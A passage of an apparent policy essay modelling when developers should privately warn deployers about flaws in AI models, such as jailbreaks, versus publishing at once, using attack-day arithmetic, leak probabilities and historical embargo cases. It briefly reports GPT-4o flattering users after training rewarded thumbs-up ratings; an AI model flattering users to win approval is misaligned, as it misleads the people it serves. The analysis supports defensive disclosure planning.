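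OpenAI needed a little time to confirm that the complaints reflected a real change, and the two days it spent watching early use of the new model were reasonable. It later admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain each update's known limitations.

The longer explanation also helped other developers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. A rival that trained its models on similar ratings could look for the same effect. A jailbreak report with that much detail might have helped attackers too.

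OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o because it hosted the model. Paul Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, pointed out that nobody could roll back an open source model this way. If GPT-4o had been downloadable, OpenAI could have published the questions that led the model to flatter users, so that firms could test their copies.

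## When a private warning reduces harm

Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, some flaws can be used by attackers. A private warning about such a flaw protects the deployers that receive it but may leave the others under attack without knowing why. These two effects can be compared with a simple model.

### Counting days of attack

Let one attack-day be the harm from a day of attacks on every deployer. A day of attacks on deployers that hold 70% of the exposure then counts as 0.7 attack-days. The comparison needs five quantities:

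- *L* is the share of exposure held by listed deployers, meaning those on the pre-notification list.
- *D* is the number of days of attack they would face after immediate publication, before their mitigation was working.
- *m* is the share of the harm that their mitigation removes.
- *q* is the chance that attackers learn of the flaw during the embargo, through a leak or independent rediscovery. (In Dunlap's sum for Xen, *q* was a daily chance of attack.)
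- *E* is the number of extra days that unlisted deployers then spend under attack without a warning.

If the developer publishes at once, listed deployers suffer *L* × *D* attack-days. A private warning lets them mitigate first, which saves *m* × *L* × *D* if the secret holds. The chance of that is 1 − *q*. If the secret escapes, the model assumes that listed deployers gain nothing, while unlisted ones suffer an extra (1 − *L*) × *E* attack-days. Unlisted deployers also face attacks after the advisory, but for equally long under either method, so those days cancel out. A private warning therefore does better when

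(1 − *q*) × *m* × *L* × *D* > *q* × (1 − *L*) × *E*

This is the same as requiring *q* to be below *mLD* ÷ (*mLD* + (1 − *L*)*E*).

All the inputs below are illustrative. *D* is 5 and *E* is 7. Five days is plausible for *D* if attacks begin three days after publication and a deployer needs eight days to mitigate the flaw. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws added to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days were typically added two to five days after their public record appeared. For *E*, seven days is the average wait if the secret leaks on a random day of a two-week embargo.

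| Share held by listed deployers (*L*) | Harm their mitigation removes (*m*) | Private warning wins if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | All of it | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | A fifth | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | All of it | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | A fifth | 0.06 |

If the fix is complete and the list covers most of the exposure, the developer can accept a less than even chance of keeping the flaw secret. If the mitigation is weak or the list's coverage is low, that chance must be much higher, and if both are true, secrecy must be almost certain.

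Some of the assumptions make private warning look worse than it is. Listed deployers may finish mitigating before the secret escapes, as Cloudflare could when it switched on its React2Shell filter in a single step. If they always did, they would keep the whole saving even if the secret escaped later. Private warning would then always be the better choice in the table's first row, and the threshold in the second row would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. The model also assumes that attacks after an escape are as heavy as attacks after publication. Bilge and Dumitraş's records suggest that attacks after an escape are usually much lighter, because fewer people know the flaw. If they were a tenth as heavy, the threshold in the third row would rise from 0.23 to 0.75.

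Other assumptions favour private warning. The model treats protecting 70% of the exposure as preventing 70% of the harm. But an attacker who wants a jailbroken open-weight model can move to an unprotected service, so *m* may be close to zero even if every listed cloud's classifier works perfectly. The model also adds everyone's harm together. Even when private warning reduces the total, unlisted deployers do worse than under immediate publication, by *q* × *E* days on average. Small hosts made this complaint about Xen's list.

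### Leaks and the size of the list

A longer list covers more exposure but includes more people who could leak. If each of *n* members leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 22% for 50 members and about 63% for 200. A 63% chance of a leak would by itself cancel the benefit of a list with 70% coverage and a complete fix.

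The right size for a list depends heavily on *p*. Suppose three cloud companies hold 60% of the exposure, the next 47 firms bring the total to 80%, and another 150 bring it to 90%. Assume also that the mitigation is complete, *D* and *E* are unchanged, and the secret can get out only through leaks. The table gives the expected reduction in harm compared with immediate publication.

| Members | Exposure covered | Attack-days saved if each member leaks with probability 0.5% | Saved with probability 0.02% |
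|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 80% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 90% | 1.2 | 4.3 |

At the higher leak rate, the 47 extra firms add slightly more risk than protection. A firm joining the three clouds would need about 0.6% of all exposure to be worth admitting at that rate, but only about 0.02% at the lower rate. In the email example, if the 5,000 small firms held the remaining 40% equally, each would have 0.008%, which is below both thresholds. A security supplier that protected several hundred of them could qualify, because admitting it would cover all of its customers' exposure.

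The higher rate probably overstates the risk from organisations that have something to lose. At 0.5% per member, Microsoft's programme of about 80 members would have leaked roughly every third month. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had sent warnings for about 200 monthly releases. Even if members caused all three suspected leaks, the rate would be about 1.5% per release, or roughly 0.02% per member, though this counts only leaks that someone noticed.

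Members' leaks aren't fully independent either. An intruder on the list's server can read everything, however few members there are. Limiting membership also doesn't stop outsiders from finding the flaw themselves. If the chance of that were 10%, the total chance of outsiders learning of the flaw would be about 30% for a list of 50 members at the higher leak rate.

### Paid early warning

A company that sells early warnings might want information to leak, while a developer that runs a free list has no obvious reason to. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) compared two ways of handling reports of flaws. Firms such as iDefense bought reports from researchers and gave the information to paying subscribers, while CERT/CC relied on voluntary reports and warned the public. In their economic model, an unregulated profit-seeking broker almost always left society worse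 off than CERT/CC did. The broker had an incentive to let information leak, because attacks on non-subscribers would persuade more people to subscribe. If the broker couldn't leak, or chose not to, its service made society better off.

The simple model contains the same incentive. A listed deployer avoids (1 − *q*) × *m* × *D* + *q* × *E* more days of attack, on average, than an unlisted one. With a complete mitigation, membership saves five days if the warning is certain to stay secret and six if it has an even chance of leaking. That same increase in leak risk takes a list covering 30% of the exposure from saving 1.5 attack-days overall to adding 1.7. A broker could therefore charge more for membership even though the list had become harmful overall.

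Even when an early-warning list is free to join, a cloud company on it can win customers if an unlisted rival is attacked. OpenSSL bans list members from advertising their early access, which removes one way to profit from this, but customers may still notice which companies were safe.

The available evidence doesn't show that leaks outweigh the benefits of private warnings. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) examined two years of security alerts. Attackers were as likely to exploit flaws that had gone through vulnerability markets as other flaws, but they took longer to start and caused fewer alerts. The journal version, published under the same title in 2012, also found a lower risk of exploitation. Because the two versions differ on risk, that result is less secure than the results on delay and volume. Brokers also chose which flaws to buy,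 and those may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully account for.

These findings challenge Kannan and Telang's assumption about how brokers behave more than they challenge their logic. A broker that expects to stay in business may protect its reputation even if a leak would bring in subscribers in the short term. But the alerts are well over a decade old, so they can't show how often secrets leak when attackers have AI tools.

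A non-profit service could charge for early warning without prolonging the delay for its own benefit. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) describes a scheme for buying a report and releasing it free to those who haven't paid, as early as possible while still covering the cost. Suppose a report costs $100,000 and stays useful for 100 days, and four companies would value having it for the whole period at $90,000, $80,000, $26,000 and $26,000. The first two would each pay $50,000 if the others had to wait at least 62.5 days. If the wait were only 50 days, the head start would be worth just $40,000 to the second company, and the purchase would fail.

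Companies can cheat the simplest version of this scheme. If the second company pretended to value the report at $26,000, the scheme would split the cost four ways and charge that company only $25,000. Guo and colleagues therefore proposed a version in which companies gain nothing by lying. They proved that its longest delay is at most four times that of a benchmark scheme. Their calculation doesn't include leaks by buyers, so it covers only part of the harm. It does show that people pay for early warning because others have to wait. A developer that wanted to fund its list this way would therefore have to keep unlisted deployers waiting even after the listed ones were ready.

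### Ending an embargo without a fix

When a complete fix exists, the model sets an end date for secrecy. The developer should publish the flaw as soon as the listed deployers have installed the fix, because further secrecy doesn't help them and the flaw may still leak.

Secrecy continues to help while a weakness has no fix. Suppose the best available filter removes a fifth of the harm, and listed deployers, who account for 70% of the exposure, have already installed it. After publication, all deployers together would suffer 0.8 attack-days of harm per day for as long as the weakness lasted. If attackers don't yet know of the weakness, another day of secrecy postpones that harm by a day. If they do know, another day of secrecy leaves the unlisted 30% without the filter, which adds 0.06 attack-days of harm (a fifth of 30%). Waiting looks better until the developer is about 93% sure that attackers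 know of the weakness.

Nobody can estimate that probability well enough to set a date for ending the embargo. If the secret had a 1% chance of getting out unnoticed on any given day, the developer would wait almost nine months. At 0.1%, it would wait more than seven years. The length of the embargo depends almost entirely on this probability, which the developer has to guess and has an interest in guessing low.

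The calculation also leaves out problems that grow during a long embargo. New customers adopt the weak model, just as cities kept issuing Mifare cards. Few people can work on a better mitigation while the weakness is secret. If work on a lasting repair speeds up only after publication, waiting delays the harm without reducing it. The developer therefore needs a rule that does not depend on this calculation.

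A fixed date is the hardest to manipulate. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the main economic argument for one. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The maker doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, so it usually takes longer than is best for society. The public body can reduce total harm by shortening the secret period, but immediate publication isn't generally best because the maker needs time to prepare a patch.

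Figures from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw, fit this account. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a released fix was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Over a similar period, Google's Chrome browser team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 50 days, so many makers could perhaps work faster under a shorter deadline. The comparison is only suggestive, since browsers update themselves and some of the other products are much harder to repair. In the latest six weeks of data, the Zero Day Initiative's median rose to 148 days, but that covers only 28 fixes.

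A deadline can't produce a repair that nobody knows how to make, but it can hurry a developer that has put off building a classifier or telling deployers to restrict their assistants. Arora and colleagues also considered flaws that some users can work around before a patch exists. Such workarounds favour a shorter secret period, because publication lets those users protect themselves. But they can sometimes increase the total harm, because the users who can protect themselves leave those who can't worse off. A public advisory about an unpatchable weakness could likewise leave firms worse off if they lack the staff to act on it.

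Another rule is to publish when the mitigation is ready. This is faster than a fixed date if everyone finishes early, but the developer has to decide whose readiness counts. If the three clouds install the email filter on days 2, 3 and 20, waiting for the slowest keeps firms with their own copies uninformed for 17 days after the second cloud is ready. The member that delayed Xen's publication in 2012 showed how much pressure one slow organisation can apply. A developer could reduce that pressure by agreeing in advance to publish once deployers with, say, 80% of the listed exposure are ready. It would also have to define "ready" as having installed the current filter, because a filter that works well might depend on research that never succeeds.

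Publishing at the first sign of attack makes sense under the model, since secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from attackers. It would be dangerous as the only rule, because attacks can go unnoticed for months. A developer can search its own records for a known prompt, but it can't see attacks on downloaded copies.

The three rules work best together. In the email example, the developer could publish when the cloud providers have installed the filter, when someone sees an attack, or on day 14, whichever comes first. The fixed limit matters most for an unpatchable weakness because the other two events may never happen, or may happen without anyone noticing.

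### How attackers respond

Secrecy is less useful if attackers can easily find flaws without help. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software makers, their users and a hacker, in which a maker reveals a flaw by releasing an update. The paper concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Easier searching raises *q*, which also shifts the simple model towards publication.

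Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is pushing that cost towards zero. They name three conditions under which a secret period works:

- Attackers don't already know the flaw.
- The maker can patch it before someone else finds it.
- After the patch comes out, attackers need long enough to work out an exploit for most users to install it.

They argue that AI weakens all three. For example, Lbath and colleagues describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026 and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended. But the time from disclosure to attack has not changed, which suggests that attackers may not yet be using these abilities at scale.

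Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders a new model before attackers can use it. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, build and test a patch, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides the model at the same time can leave the defender no better off, whereas early access gives the defender time to complete these steps. The result depends partly on estimates of the models' abilities by a panel of language models. The defender in the game can also see the attacker's progress, which real defenders seldom can.

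In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied a real head start of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use the model. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change detectably relative to large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the organisations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. However, public exploit code increased roughly in line with disclosures.

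The result is relevant to how much harm publication does, although early access to a model isn't the same as early warning of a particular flaw. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets, so most published flaws lead to few or no attacks. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise in attacks, but they do rule out a doubling.

The simple model assumes that attackers will use the flaw if the developer publishes it. Suppose they would use it only one time in five, while anyone who learned of it during the embargo would always use it. A private warning then prevents only a fifth as much harm, and the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 0.63 to 0.25. A private list is worth its risks mainly for flaws that many attackers would want. A developer that sends every minor report to the list creates more chances for a leak but adds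 little protection.

### The earlier cases in the model's terms

In the table below, "listed" means warned early, whether or not a formal list existed. The last column gives the longest time unlisted deployers could have gone without a warning, which is an upper limit on *E*.

| Case | Listed share (*L*) | What early warning saved (*m* and *D*) | Whether attackers learned early (*q*) | Upper limit on *E* |
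|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Linux embargo, 2026 | Most distributions, but not their users | Time to prepare updates | Rarely, as far as anyone knows | About 7 days |
| Dirty Frag | The same | Almost nothing | An outsider published an exploit the same day | 4 hours |
| Xen's XSA-108 | Several large hosts, some added days before publication | All the attacks, for hosts that installed the fix early | No known case | Less than a month |
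| Heartbleed | Some of the largest sites | All later attacks through the flaw | No known attack, but a second team found it | 17 days |
| React2Shell | Sites behind the warned companies' filters | Most early attacks, until people found bypasses | No attack seen | 2 to 4 days |
| Exchange, 2021 | Customers of some security companies | Some attacks, but the amount is unknown | Yes, before any member heard | 34 days after the first report of attacks |
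| Meltdown and Spectre | The largest clouds | Part of the risk, with some faulty updates | No known attack, but several teams found the flaws | 216 days |
| Cryptography, 2026 | A few governments and companies | A faster switch, with no help for messages already recorded | Unknown | Several months |
| Claude Fable 5 | All users, because Anthropic controlled the model | Nothing that deployers could do themselves | No known misuse | None after the shutdown |

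The *q* column records what happened in each case, not how likely that outcome was. An embargo can hold by luck, and we can't rerun it to check. The cases are also famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often a typical embargo succeeds.

React2Shell was the case best suited to private warning because the filters covered many sites, worked on the first day and needed only a few days of secrecy. Meltdown and Spectre show how a long embargo can do more harm than warning a well-chosen list of recipients prevents. Suppose early warning would have spared clouds with 70% of the exposure 30 days of attack. If the secret leaked on a random day, the others would have waited 108 days on average, so private warning would have reduced harm only if *q* was below about 0.39. The true limit was probably lower because the mitigations were incomplete.

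With Exchange, *q* was 1 from the start, so publishing before the patch is the better choice under the model, provided that organisations could act usefully on the warning.
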